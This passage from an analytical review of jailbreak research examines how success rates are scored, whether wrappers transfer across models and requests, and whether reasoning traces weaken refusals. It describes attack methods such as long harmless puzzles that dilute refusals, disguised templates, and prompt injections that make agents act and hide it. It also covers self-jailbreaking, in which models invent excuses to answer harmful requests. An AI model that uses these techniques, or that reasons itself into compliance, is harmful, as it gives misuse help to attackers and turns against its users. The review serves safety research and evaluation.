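Li and colleagues had five people check the replies AE-CoT drew from the target models, and counted a success when at least three agreed that a reply violated safety policy. This gave success rates two to eight percentage points lower than GPT-4o's scoring did on all six models. The rate for GPT-5 fell from 54% to 48%. AE-CoT's high success rates are therefore not just a product of GPT-4o's errors. Similar totals can still hide disagreement about individual replies, and the two methods used different criteria, since a reply can violate a policy without containing much that is useful.

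Human checks can also reveal errors in the test data. Two people reviewed 145 items for Zhou and colleagues, including 100 in which a wrapper had changed a judge's verdict. They confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90 of the 100. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. One reviewer was an author of the study, and the other independently checked only 40 items.

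Other searches have had less scrutiny. Ma and colleagues report that RedDarwin's judge agreed strongly with human reviewers on a sample of replies. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues leave human review of ContextualJailbreak to future work.

None of these checks shows that the harmful instructions would work. A judge can recognise that a reply is specific, confident and complete without knowing whether its steps are correct. The top score on ContextualJailbreak's scale requires a guide that a novice could follow, but such a guide may still be wrong. Researchers can't just test dangerous instructions, so they need experts or a checklist of what a correct answer to each request must contain. Zhou and colleagues cite two 2026 projects, GuidedBench and JailMeter, as evidence that many attacks with success rates near 100% produce incomplete harmful content, and that criteria written for each case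 make judges more consistent.

An attack success rate (ASR) based on policy violations can overstate how much an attack would help someone cause harm, though it still shows that the model failed to refuse. Policy violations are a reasonable measure of whether safety training holds, but the accuracy and completeness of the answers matter much more for assessing actual misuse.

### Testing policies instead of fixed requests

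All the success rates above depend on a list of requests. Hu and colleagues point out that no list can cover every risk, and that a developer could train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer in general. They propose using written policies instead, each describing a category of harmful content. The attacker can then write any request that falls under a policy, and a judge decides whether the reply violates it.

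Because there is no fixed number of requests, this approach needs a different measure of success. Hu and colleagues use 14 policies and eight languages, which makes 112 combinations, and give the attacker 10,000 prompts for each. A combination counts as covered if more than 1,000 different prompts succeed. Coverage is the share of combinations that pass:

Coverage = (number of combinations with more than 1,000 successes) / 112

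An attack that passed in 84 combinations would have a coverage of 75%. Coverage also depends on a threshold, so a success rate of 11% in a combination counts the same as one of 90%.

Hu and colleagues add two further measures. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each combination. Fidelity compares the perplexity of the attacker's prompts with that of real users' prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If real prompts had a perplexity of 40 and the attacker's prompts 80, fidelity would be 0.5. An attacker can often raise coverage by repeating one effective trick or using unnatural language, but this lowers diversity or fidelity.

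These measures work less well for reusable wrappers. Hu and colleagues reject any prompt that shares too many pairs of neighbouring words with an earlier success, so that an attacker can't count slight variations as new discoveries. If one long wrapper worked with 1,000 different requests, the test would reject most of the resulting prompts as duplicates because they would be nearly identical. A universal jailbreak could therefore get a low coverage score, even though working with so many requests is what makes it dangerous.

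## Whether found wrappers work on other requests and models

AE-CoT, AutoRAN and ContextualJailbreak all start a new search for each request and each target model. Their success rates measure how often an attacker with access to a model can find a wrapper that works on it, but not whether that wrapper would transfer, meaning work unchanged on a request or model not used in the search.

### Four claims and the tests they need

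The claim that a wrapper works generally can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| The wrapper also works | What stays the same | What must be new |
|---|---|---|
| on new requests | Wrapper and target model | Requests that the search did not use, without near-copies of those it did |
| on new models | Wrapper and requests | Models that gave the search no feedback |
| after an update | Wrapper, requests and judge | A later version of the same model |
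| in a new harmful domain | Wrapper and target model | An entire category of harm that the search left out |

In all four tests, researchers have to freeze the wrapper first. Searching again on each new target answers a different question, as these invented success rates show:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Wrapper B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 37% |
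| Wrapper C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 37% |

Separate searches could find the best wrapper for each model and report 90% every time, although no single wrapper averages more than 37%. In general, if Sⱼ(w) is the success rate of wrapper w on model j and there are m models, then

(1/m) × Σⱼ max over w of Sⱼ(w) ≥ max over w of (1/m) × Σⱼ Sⱼ(w)

Running a separate search on each model estimates the left side. The right side is the best result that any single wrapper can achieve across all the models. The two sides are equal only if the same wrapper is best on every model.

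A frozen wrapper's success rate also needs baselines. One is the success rate of plain requests, because a weak target may answer many of them without any wrapper. Another is the success rate of the wrapper's starting version. If it matches the final version's, the search added nothing that transfers. Rerunning the wrapper on its original target also helps, because it shows how much of a drop elsewhere could be chance.

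### RedDarwin's frozen attacks

RedDarwin tests the first two claims. Ma and colleagues developed its attacks on AdvBench requests and four models. They then ran 16 of the attacks, unchanged, on 50 StrongREJECT requests against the same four models and three others. The 16 were the five original attacks and eleven evolved ones with the best development scores in their groups. The table gives average success rates.

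| | Development | New requests, same four models | New requests, three unseen models | New requests, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Evolved attacks | 91.8% | 85.0% | 64.6% | 76.3% |

Both groups of attacks did worse on the new requests, but the evolved attacks kept most of their advantage. Some of the drop was to be expected, because choosing attacks by their development scores favours those that got lucky in development.

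The original attacks did almost equally well on the four development models and the three unseen ones. Nobody had tuned them on either group, which suggests that the two groups were about equally hard. The evolved attacks did 20 points worse on the unseen models than on the development models. Most of that loss therefore probably comes from tuning to the development models, though the comparison is rough because there were only five original attacks.

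Results also varied widely across the unseen models. The evolved attacks averaged 87.5% on MiniMax M3 and 60.9% on GLM-5.3 Flash, far above the originals on both. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the evolved attacks averaged 45.5% and the originals 46.0%, so evolution did not improve the average there. The overall average could have been much higher or lower with three different unseen models.

One evolved attack, CensureCite, shows how a very high development score can shrink:

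| Test of CensureCite | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Development requests, four models | 193 of 200 | 96.5% |
| New requests, same four models | 175 of 200 | 87.5% |
| New requests, three unseen models | 65 of 150 | 43.3% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for nearly all of the first drop. On the new requests, CensureCite succeeded 29 times out of 50 on that model, compared with 146 times out of 150 on three other development models combined. Its success rate on DeepSeek V4 Flash therefore fell to 58%, from at least 86% in development, even if all seven of its development failures were on that model. On the unseen models, it succeeded on 76% of requests with MiniMax M3, 42% with GLM-5.3 Flash and 12% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

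Another evolved attack, RACE 2.0, had one of the lowest development scores of the eleven, at 78%, but the best result on Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 84%. Ma and colleagues take this as a reason to keep many attacks instead of only the top scorers.

These tests froze the attack programs, but some of those programs, such as TAP 2.0, a revision of a search method, query the target and respond to its replies. A frozen program can therefore send different text to different models, so the results show that attack procedures transfer, but not necessarily that any fixed wrapper does. RedDarwin's 100% success on GPT-5.6-Sol is weaker evidence of transfer, because the agent could rewrite the attacks during that test.

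### From harder targets to easier ones

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed ContextualJailbreak's scripts word for word on other models, with the same requests, so this tests only whether the scripts work on new models. The table gives the share of scripts that scored 4 or 5. It lists the models from hardest to easiest to jailbreak, based on the average success rate of five attacks, which ranged from 31% against gpt-oss-120b to 63% against Qwen3-8B.

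| Source of the scripts | On gpt-oss-120b | On gpt-oss-20b | On Llama 3.1 70B | On Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 72% | 46% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24% | – | 70% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 8% | – | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 16% | 64% | – |

In all six pairs of models, scripts transferred better from the harder model to the easier one (72% on average) than in the other direction (20%).

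This pattern can arise without anything special about the scripts from hard models. Suppose every wrapper has a strength between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely, and a model produces a harmful answer whenever the strength exceeds its threshold. One model has a threshold of 3 and another a threshold of 8. Every wrapper that works on the harder model also works on the easier one. Of those that work on the easier model, only

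(10 − 8) / (10 − 3) = 2/7

or 29% work on the harder one. Since ContextualJailbreak stops at the first top score, a search on an easy model rarely gets as far as the stronger scripts.

Success on a very easy target also reveals little about a wrapper. Qwen3-8B gave nearly complete answers to 33% of plain requests, and a set of hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against it on every request. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0% and 8%.

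Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 scripts that had received the top score on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them on five commercial models:

| Target model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | No harmful content (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% | 25 |

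These rates leave out the requests on which the original search failed. The search reached the top score on 72% of its 50 requests. If 70% of those successes carry over to GPT-5, an attacker would get a nearly complete answer to about half of the 50.

The scripts did far worse on both Claude models, and the larger one, Opus 4.7, resisted them no better than Sonnet 4.6. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's safety training, not to model size. But they tested commercial services, so filters around the models could also have contributed. A fresh search might still work where transferred scripts do poorly. DARWIN, which adapts to its target, succeeded on most requests with Sonnet 4.6, although a different judge scored the replies.

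### A competition in prompt injection

The largest transfer experiment concerns indirect prompt injection, an attack related to jailbreaking. The attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the harmful answer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide this from the user. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successful attacks. The organisers then reran 2,679 of these on all 13 models and two others.

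Attacks again transferred more easily from harder targets to easier ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model, succeeded in 44% to 81% of reruns on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much easier target, succeeded in 25% to 64% of reruns on the more vulnerable models, but in 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

The attacks were also unreliable on the models they had originally broken. Dziemian and colleagues reran them on those models and report success rates of at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. A 44% success rate on another model may therefore be nearly as high as the rate on the original target. With only 44 attacks, the 95% interval around 44% is about 30% to 59%. The attacks also weren't fully independent, since participants had broken Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

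Some attacks needed very few changes between tasks. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. By contrast, the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

These results apply only loosely to automated searches for jailbreak wrappers. People wrote the attacks and could adapt what worked on one model before trying another, which may have helped the attacks transfer. The organisers also switched off reasoning for most of the models to treat them alike.

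### Templates that transfer unevenly

Kim and colleagues tested their three original M2S templates and two evolved ones on five models, using 100 prompts per template on each model. The average success rate was 64.8% on Qwen3-235B, 64.4% on GPT-4.1 and 47.0% on Claude 4 Sonnet. All 1,000 trials on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed.

Evolution didn't make the templates more transferable. Across the five models, the best evolved template averaged a 36.6% success rate and the best original 36.0%, a difference of three successes in 500 trials. The other evolved template did worse than all three originals.

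The zeros for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are hard to interpret. If the five-model test included ordinary requests, as the main M2S experiment probably did, both models should have had some successes just from answering those. A technical fault, such as empty replies, could also produce zeros. Kim and colleagues caution that zero successes with these prompts don't prove that a model is immune, and other templates have worked very well on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

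One of these is TrojFill, from *The Trojan Example* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), which succeeded on 88% of requests with that model. It puts every request into the same template and searches only over ways to disguise the request's key words. Prompts tuned on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 91% of requests with GPT-4o, 96% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87% with DeepSeek-V3.1.

The search probably explains little of this transfer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, TrojFill's first attempt already succeeded on about 92% of requests, so prompts tuned on another model did hardly any better. Without any disguise, the template still succeeded on 88%. The transfer between these models seems to come mainly from the template, which Liu and colleagues wrote themselves.

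Prompts tuned on GPT-4o succeeded on only 17% of requests to Llama 3 8B. The model rarely refused, but it often failed to decode the disguised words and wrote incoherent text. Prompts tuned on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 93% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently because the search had settled on simpler disguises.

TrojFill had its lowest success rate on Llama 3 8B, so these results fit the usual direction of transfer. But the model was hard to attack because it was less capable, not because it was safer. A transfer test that reports only successes doesn't show whether a model refused a wrapper or couldn't follow it.

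Wang and Wang (2026), in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, studied transfer between reasoning models. Their attack starts with a harmless question and tries to put harmful content into the model's reasoning without changing its final answer. They counted any harm score above 1 out of 5 as a success, which is a low threshold. They built a separate query for each question and replayed the best-performing ones on other models. The table compares the results of these replayed queries with those of queries built for the target itself, averaged over three sets of questions.

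| Queries built for | Target model | Success with transferred queries | Success with queries built for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek R1 | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Qwen2.5-Max | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| o4-mini | Qwen2.5-Max | 69.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | o4-mini | 48.7% | 79.0% |

On one set of common-sense questions, queries built for Qwen2.5-Max succeeded 91% of the time on DeepSeek R1 but only 40% on o4-mini. Queries built for o4-mini succeeded 86% of the time on that set, so o4-mini was vulnerable to this kind of attack, but not to many of the queries that worked on Qwen2.5-Max. Wang and Wang think OpenAI's stronger safety training explains the difference.

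### After an update and in other domains

An independent researcher accidentally created a reusable jailbreak template in September 2025 while building a program to generate training data for AI monitors. The researcher withheld the template and later tested it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The researcher ran no search and did not change the template for individual models. Only a perfect score from the judge counted as a success. The table shows results for some of the models, with reasoning off (or at the lowest available setting) and on.

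| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |

One fixed template can work on models from several companies. It worked less well on newer Claude, Gemini and Kimi models than on older ones, but equally well on older and newer DeepSeek models. Turning reasoning on made a large difference to how well it worked on Kimi K2.5 and almost none on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

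The zeros for the newer Claude models may partly reflect filters, since Anthropic's service returned no text for about half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet. The researcher had also begun reporting the template to developers in September 2025, so later models may have resisted it because developers had prepared for it, rather than because the models were safer in general.

The best evidence here on the effect of updating an existing model, as opposed to releasing a new generation, concerns Grok 4. In the autumn of 2025, the researcher found that Grok 4 was one of the models on which the template worked most reliably. In the later test, the template succeeded on 11% of requests. The company that runs Grok 4 may have added a filter, but the size of the change is uncertain because the first result came from informal trials.

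In the prompt-injection competition, the same set of attacks succeeded in 45% of runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison is biased against the older model, because the set included up to 369 attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) that participants had chosen for their success on it. Even if all of those had succeeded again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

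There is less evidence about new harmful domains. The withheld template succeeded in every category on the models it could jailbreak. Across all models and settings, it succeeded on 47% of cyber requests and 37% of the others. The gap was much wider on Gemini 3.1 Pro with minimal reasoning, where it succeeded on 26 of 29 cyber requests (90%) and 35 of the other 150 (23%). Someone who tested only cyber requests would have greatly overestimated its success in other domains.

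A stricter test would be to tune a wrapper on one kind of harm and then try it on another. None of the searches above did this. RedDarwin's development and test requests came from different collections, but both cover many kinds of harm.

### Why wrappers transfer

One possible explanation for transfer between models is that they learn from similar data and come to represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

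Here, a jailbreak's strength is its average score over the ten replies, and its success is its best score. A prompt that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has a success of 1 but a strength of 0.1, while a prompt that scores 0.8 every time has a success and a strength of 0.8.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in one of its later layers. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, then

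similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If the two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 33%.

A jailbreak's strength on one model was a better predictor of its success on another when the two models were similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer by this measure, while dissimilar pairs varied widely. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

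Similar models might also share other features that cause transfer, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate another, using only the other model's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks for the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated. The experiment covered only three pairs of models, and none of the study's 20 models was a reasoning model. Still, it is the strongest causal evidence here and suggests that an attacker could build a useful stand-in for a commercial model from its ordinary answers.

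ContextualJailbreak's scripts succeeded 70% of the time when they moved from gpt-oss-120b to Qwen3-8B and 2% in the other direction. A difference in how easy the two models are to jailbreak explains this gap much better than similarity does, as in the example with thresholds. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer works better in one of them.

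Those differences can't be the whole explanation, because they would put the attacks in the same order on every model. In RedDarwin's results, CensureCite beat RACE 2.0 by 76% to 64% on MiniMax M3 but lost to it by 12% to 84% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so models must also differ in which attacks they are vulnerable to.

Dziemian and colleagues propose, as a third explanation, that attacks that break well-defended models exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. This would explain why attacks transfer between different companies' models, since all the companies train their models to follow instructions. The evidence is indirect. The main evidence from the competition is that attacks on robust models transfer widely, but the threshold example produces the same pattern without any such weakness.

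The same wrapper can also work on different models for different reasons. The researcher who withheld the 23-model template tested it with each of its six components removed in turn. Removing the most important one lowered success by 98 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four of the others mattered a lot on some models and little on others. Removing a component also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected success. If a wrapper combines five tricks, and each model has an independent 30% chance of being vulnerable to each trick, then about 83% of models (1 − 0.7⁵) are vulnerable to at least one, so the wrapper could look universal even though most models share no single weakness.

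Weak targets therefore mostly explain which direction wrappers transfer in, and similar training probably explains some of how much they transfer. A proper test of the instruction-following explanation would compare versions of one model with the same safety training that differ in how strictly they follow instructions.

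## Whether the reasoning itself is the weak point

Several papers argue that the reasoning trace is itself a weakness. If wrappers transfer because every chat model follows instructions, however, it should matter little whether the target writes a trace. OpenAI had presented deliberative alignment as a way for reasoning to make refusals more reliable, but *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes its results as a direct challenge to the assumption that more reasoning means more robustness.

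### Two explanations and three controls

A wrapper could exploit something that happens only when a model reasons. For example, a long trace might crowd out the harmful request, or the trace might reach a false conclusion that the answer then follows. Alternatively, the wrapper could exploit a general tendency to follow instructions and continue in line with the surrounding text. Both explanations predict that wrappers will work on reasoning models, so a high success rate on those models can't decide between them. Three controls can help:

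| Control | If the weakness is specific to reasoning | If the weakness is general |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, reasoning on and off | The wrapper adds more with reasoning on | The wrapper adds about as much either way |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | Success changes with the length of the trace | Success stays about the same |
| Same prompt, edited trace | Small edits to the trace change the answer | The answer depends mostly on the prompt |

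The on/off control needs four success rates, because reasoning may also change how a model responds to plain requests. If A is the success rate, the extra effect of the wrapper when the model reasons is

D = [A(wrapper, on) − A(plain, on)] − [A(wrapper, off) − A(plain, off)]

Suppose plain requests succeed 2% of the time with reasoning on and 10% with it off, while wrapped requests succeed 62% of the time with reasoning on and 70% with it off. The wrapper adds 60 percentage points either way, so D, the difference between the two gains, is 0. If wrapped requests succeeded only 20% of the time with reasoning off, the wrapper would add 10 points there instead of 60. D would then be 50 points, and most of the wrapper's effect would depend on reasoning.

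Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason is a weaker control, because the two also differ in training.

### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

The attack by Zhao and colleagues surrounds a request with a long, harmless puzzle so that the target writes a long trace about the puzzle. An attacker model drafts the prompts. After each attempt, the program records whether the target refused and how long its trace was, and uses both to revise the prompt.

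The main test used the first 100 requests in HarmBench and compared the attack with three others aimed at reasoning models.

| Target model | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Mousetrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 60% | 69% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% | 61% | 60% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 11% | 5% | 22% |

AutoRAN did much worse here than in its own paper, where it succeeded on all 50 HarmBench requests with o4-mini. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on how Zhao and colleagues ran and judged the other attacks. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the targets. Even so, their attack's 94% success rate on Claude 4 Sonnet is striking, since the other three attacks reached 22% at most.

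All four targets are reasoning models, so these results can't show that the attack needs reasoning. Besides changing the length of the trace, the wrapper makes the prompt longer, and in one published example it rewords the request as part of the puzzle. A better comparison would use an equally long harmless text that requires no solving, with the request worded the same way.

### Does longer reasoning weaken refusals?

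Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning in s1-32B, an open reasoning model, without using the puzzle. When they cut the reasoning down to a short placeholder, the model complied with harmful requests 27% of the time. It complied 51% of the time with its usual reasoning and 80% of the time with a prompt that encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

The first two figures are nearly a controlled comparison of s1-32B with reasoning on and off, and they suggest that reasoning makes it less safe. The third is harder to interpret because the prompt changed along with the trace, and encouraging a model to work carefully on a problem also encourages it to answer. s1-32B was an easy target anyway, since it complied about half the time with no wrapper. It is a poor guide to models whose developers trained them to check requests against a policy.

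Zhao and colleagues ran the full attack on GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, for 50 requests at three settings of reasoning effort. It succeeded on 36 requests at minimal effort, 38 at low and 34 at high. These differences are well within chance, since the 95% interval around 36 out of 50 runs from 58% to 83%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness. The GPT-5-mini results support this, but not the stronger claim that longer reasoning weakens refusals. If the attack depended on a long reasoning trace, it should have done much worse at minimal reasoning effort.

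The model may instead have solved the puzzle in its visible answer, before the harmful part. A long stretch of harmless text would still precede the harmful content. But a model that never writes a reasoning trace could produce the same text, so the weakness would not be specific to reasoning models.

### The refusal signal in Qwen3-14B

To study why the attack works, Zhao and colleagues needed access to a model's internals, so they switched to Qwen3-14B, an open model. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, and took the difference:

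v = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They call v the refusal direction. After scaling it to length 1, they used it to calculate a refusal score for any prompt:

R = h · v

Here h is the activation of the last input token, and the dot product measures how far h points in the direction v.

Two interventions showed that the direction v affects whether the model answers a request. Removing v from the activations raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding v while the model processed harmless requests cut the share it answered from 94% to 1%.

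Earlier research found a similar direction in models without reasoning traces, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-14B uses the same kind of signal. This part of their evidence suggests that reasoning models share this mechanism with other models.

They then measured R for traces of about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. With harmful requests, R fell in the later layers as the traces grew longer, and gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues call this refusal dilution. A model computes each new activation partly from a mix of earlier tokens, weighted by attention. If harmless tokens take up more of the weight, the harmful request contributes less.

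As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose R is 10 times the share of attention that goes to the harmful request, and the model refuses when R is at least 1. If the request receives 20% of the attention, R is 2 and the model refuses. If a long puzzle reduces that share to 5%, R falls to 0.5 and the model complies.

This mechanism doesn't require the model to write the harmless tokens itself, so an attacker could put them all in the prompt. If refusal dilution is the right explanation, the weakness lies in long contexts generally, and reasoning models are more exposed to it because they write so much.

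### Attention to the harmful words

Zhao and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-14B directly. They divided the total attention weight on the harmful words in the prompt by the total on the puzzle. This ratio fell, mostly in layers 15 to 35, as the traces grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

They write that using a ratio removes the influence of length, but this is true only if the puzzle stays the same length. If they used longer puzzles to get longer traces, the ratio would fall even if every word received equal attention. For example, with 10 harmful words, lengthening the puzzle from 100 words to 400 would lower the ratio from 10/100 to 10/400.

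To test causation, Zhao and colleagues switched off 60 attention heads (the components that compute the attention weights) in which the ratio fell as length increased. The refusal score R then barely differed between harmful and harmless requests. Switching off random heads had much less effect.

These 60 heads evidently help Qwen3-14B refuse. But the test doesn't show that the puzzle works by weakening them, because the researchers switched them off by hand. A more direct test would keep the puzzle in place, restore the heads' attention to the request, and check whether the refusals came back.

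Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, compared successful and failed jailbreaks. They ran 100 attempts on Qwen3-8B, of which 42 succeeded according to human reviewers. For each attempt, they calculated

AP = attention to harmful words / attention to all words

once for the prompt and once for the reasoning trace. Successful attempts tended to have a lower AP in the prompt and a higher AP in the trace. In one pair of examples, the failed attempt had 4.3% in the prompt and 0.7% in the trace, while the successful one had 2.7% and 6.8%.

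The lower figure for the prompt fits the dilution account. However, the attempts used different kinds of wrapper, and a longer wrapper reduces the share of harmful words in the prompt whether or not the reduction is why it succeeds.

The higher attention to the trace may be a result of the attack's success rather than a cause. Lin and colleagues measured attention from the tokens in the final answer. An answer that carries out a harmful plan has to draw on the parts of the trace that describe the plan, whereas a short refusal doesn't. They attribute the higher attention partly to the model's need to keep referring to a harmful goal while working towards it.

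Lin and colleagues also built a search that rewards prompts for producing this attention pattern, and they report that it beats existing attacks. But the search can also choose among 17 ways of rewriting a prompt, including ten kinds of persuasion, so that comparison alone can't show that attention causes the success. The right baseline would be the same search with an ordinary reward.

Attention can also be changed through training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep their attention the same with and without a wrapper, which made jailbreaks less effective. Most of the models were ordinary chat models, which again suggests that the role of attention isn't specific to reasoning.

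### When the trace reaches the wrong conclusion

The attacks in *Strong but Brittle*, by Chen and colleagues, target the reasoning stage more directly by confusing a model about whether its safety reasoning has finished. On the gpt-oss models, two of them succeeded on more than 85% of requests at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

More reasoning effort therefore didn't restore refusals, but this is limited evidence about the value of reasoning. Extra effort can only help if the model uses it to examine the request, which these attacks are designed to prevent.

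Other tests in the paper come closer to the edited-trace control. When Chen and colleagues stripped one attack down to only its false signal that reasoning had finished, its success rate fell from 66.5% to 6.4%. To get an answer, the attack had to both skip the safety reasoning and give the model text that supported answering.

They then prepared two runs of gpt-oss-20b for each of 50 harmful requests, one with reasoning that led to a refusal and one with reasoning that led to an answer. Copying the activations for the reasoning from one run into the other switched the outcome all 50 times. The paper is inconsistent about which way the outcomes switched, but either direction would be strong evidence that the reasoning determines whether the model refuses.

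The same mechanism worked on questions unrelated to safety. When Chen and colleagues supplied incorrect reasoning about subjects such as geography and chemistry, the model gave the corresponding wrong answer to 16 of 20 questions. They conclude that this weakness is a general property of how models use earlier reasoning.

This weakness also follows from the way these models work. The model draws its answer from p(answer | prompt, trace), where the trace is just earlier text. Chen and colleagues took reasoning that gpt-oss-20b had written, fed it back as if a user had supplied it, and found identical next-token probabilities. The result was certain in advance because they had kept every token in the same position, but it illustrates that the model has no separate record of who wrote the text.

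Models differ in how much their refusals depend on the reasoning stage. The attack that tries to end safety reasoning early succeeded on about 62% of StrongREJECT requests with gpt-oss-20b, but on less than 2% with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Chen and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 can still refuse after its reasoning is cut short. The attack may also have failed to confuse it in the first place.

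One experiment compared two attacks on three commercial models. The first interferes with the model's reasoning, and the second only rewords the request. Each model received 100 requests, and a reply counted as a success if it scored above a low threshold of 0.1 out of 1.

| Target model | Interfering with the reasoning | Rewording the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 33% |
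| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 29% |

These results support a more modest claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the vulnerability is intrinsic to models that reason before they answer. Interfering with the reasoning succeeded more often on all three models, but rewording alone had a success rate about 70% to 76% as high. On Claude Opus 4.8, rewording had the higher average harm score, 16.7 out of 100 compared with 13.9.

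### Self-jailbreaking

Sometimes the model reaches the false conclusion without a wrapper. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that developers had trained further on mathematics, code or similar problems to make them reason. After this training, the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that the models answered rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%.

In many of the traces, the model justified answering a harmful request with a reason the user had never offered, such as that the user might be a security professional or might be writing fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When asked directly, the models also classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

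The models had therefore kept the knowledge that they needed to refuse. They also apparently had not learned the justifications from their reasoning data, since Yong and Bach found no common phrases of this kind when they searched the training data of s1.1, a model from the same family as s1-32B.

To test whether the justifications had an effect, they paused s1.1-7B at such a sentence and had it write replacements until one made no excuse for the request. They kept the earlier text the same. They then measured the change in two internal scores, calculated much like the refusal score R.

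| Sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking sentence | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This edited-trace control is well designed because only one sentence differs. It shows that the justifications change the model's internal state, but it measures two internal scores rather than the share of requests the model finally answers. Yong and Bach provide some evidence that these internal changes affect refusals. When they raised the perceived-harmfulness score after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model went back to refusing some requests.

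Two other findings suggest that these sentences are only part of the explanation. The sentences appeared in about 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, so the other cases must have had a different cause. And s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance score than its predecessor at the last token of the prompt, so training had made it more willing to answer before it wrote any reasoning.

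Yong and Bach later added safety examples to the training data. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests, yet about 37% of its safe replies still came after a reasoning trace that contained a self-jailbreaking sentence. Such a sentence evidently doesn't force a model to comply, and the outcome also depends on the model's training.

### Reasoning training and reasoning at run time

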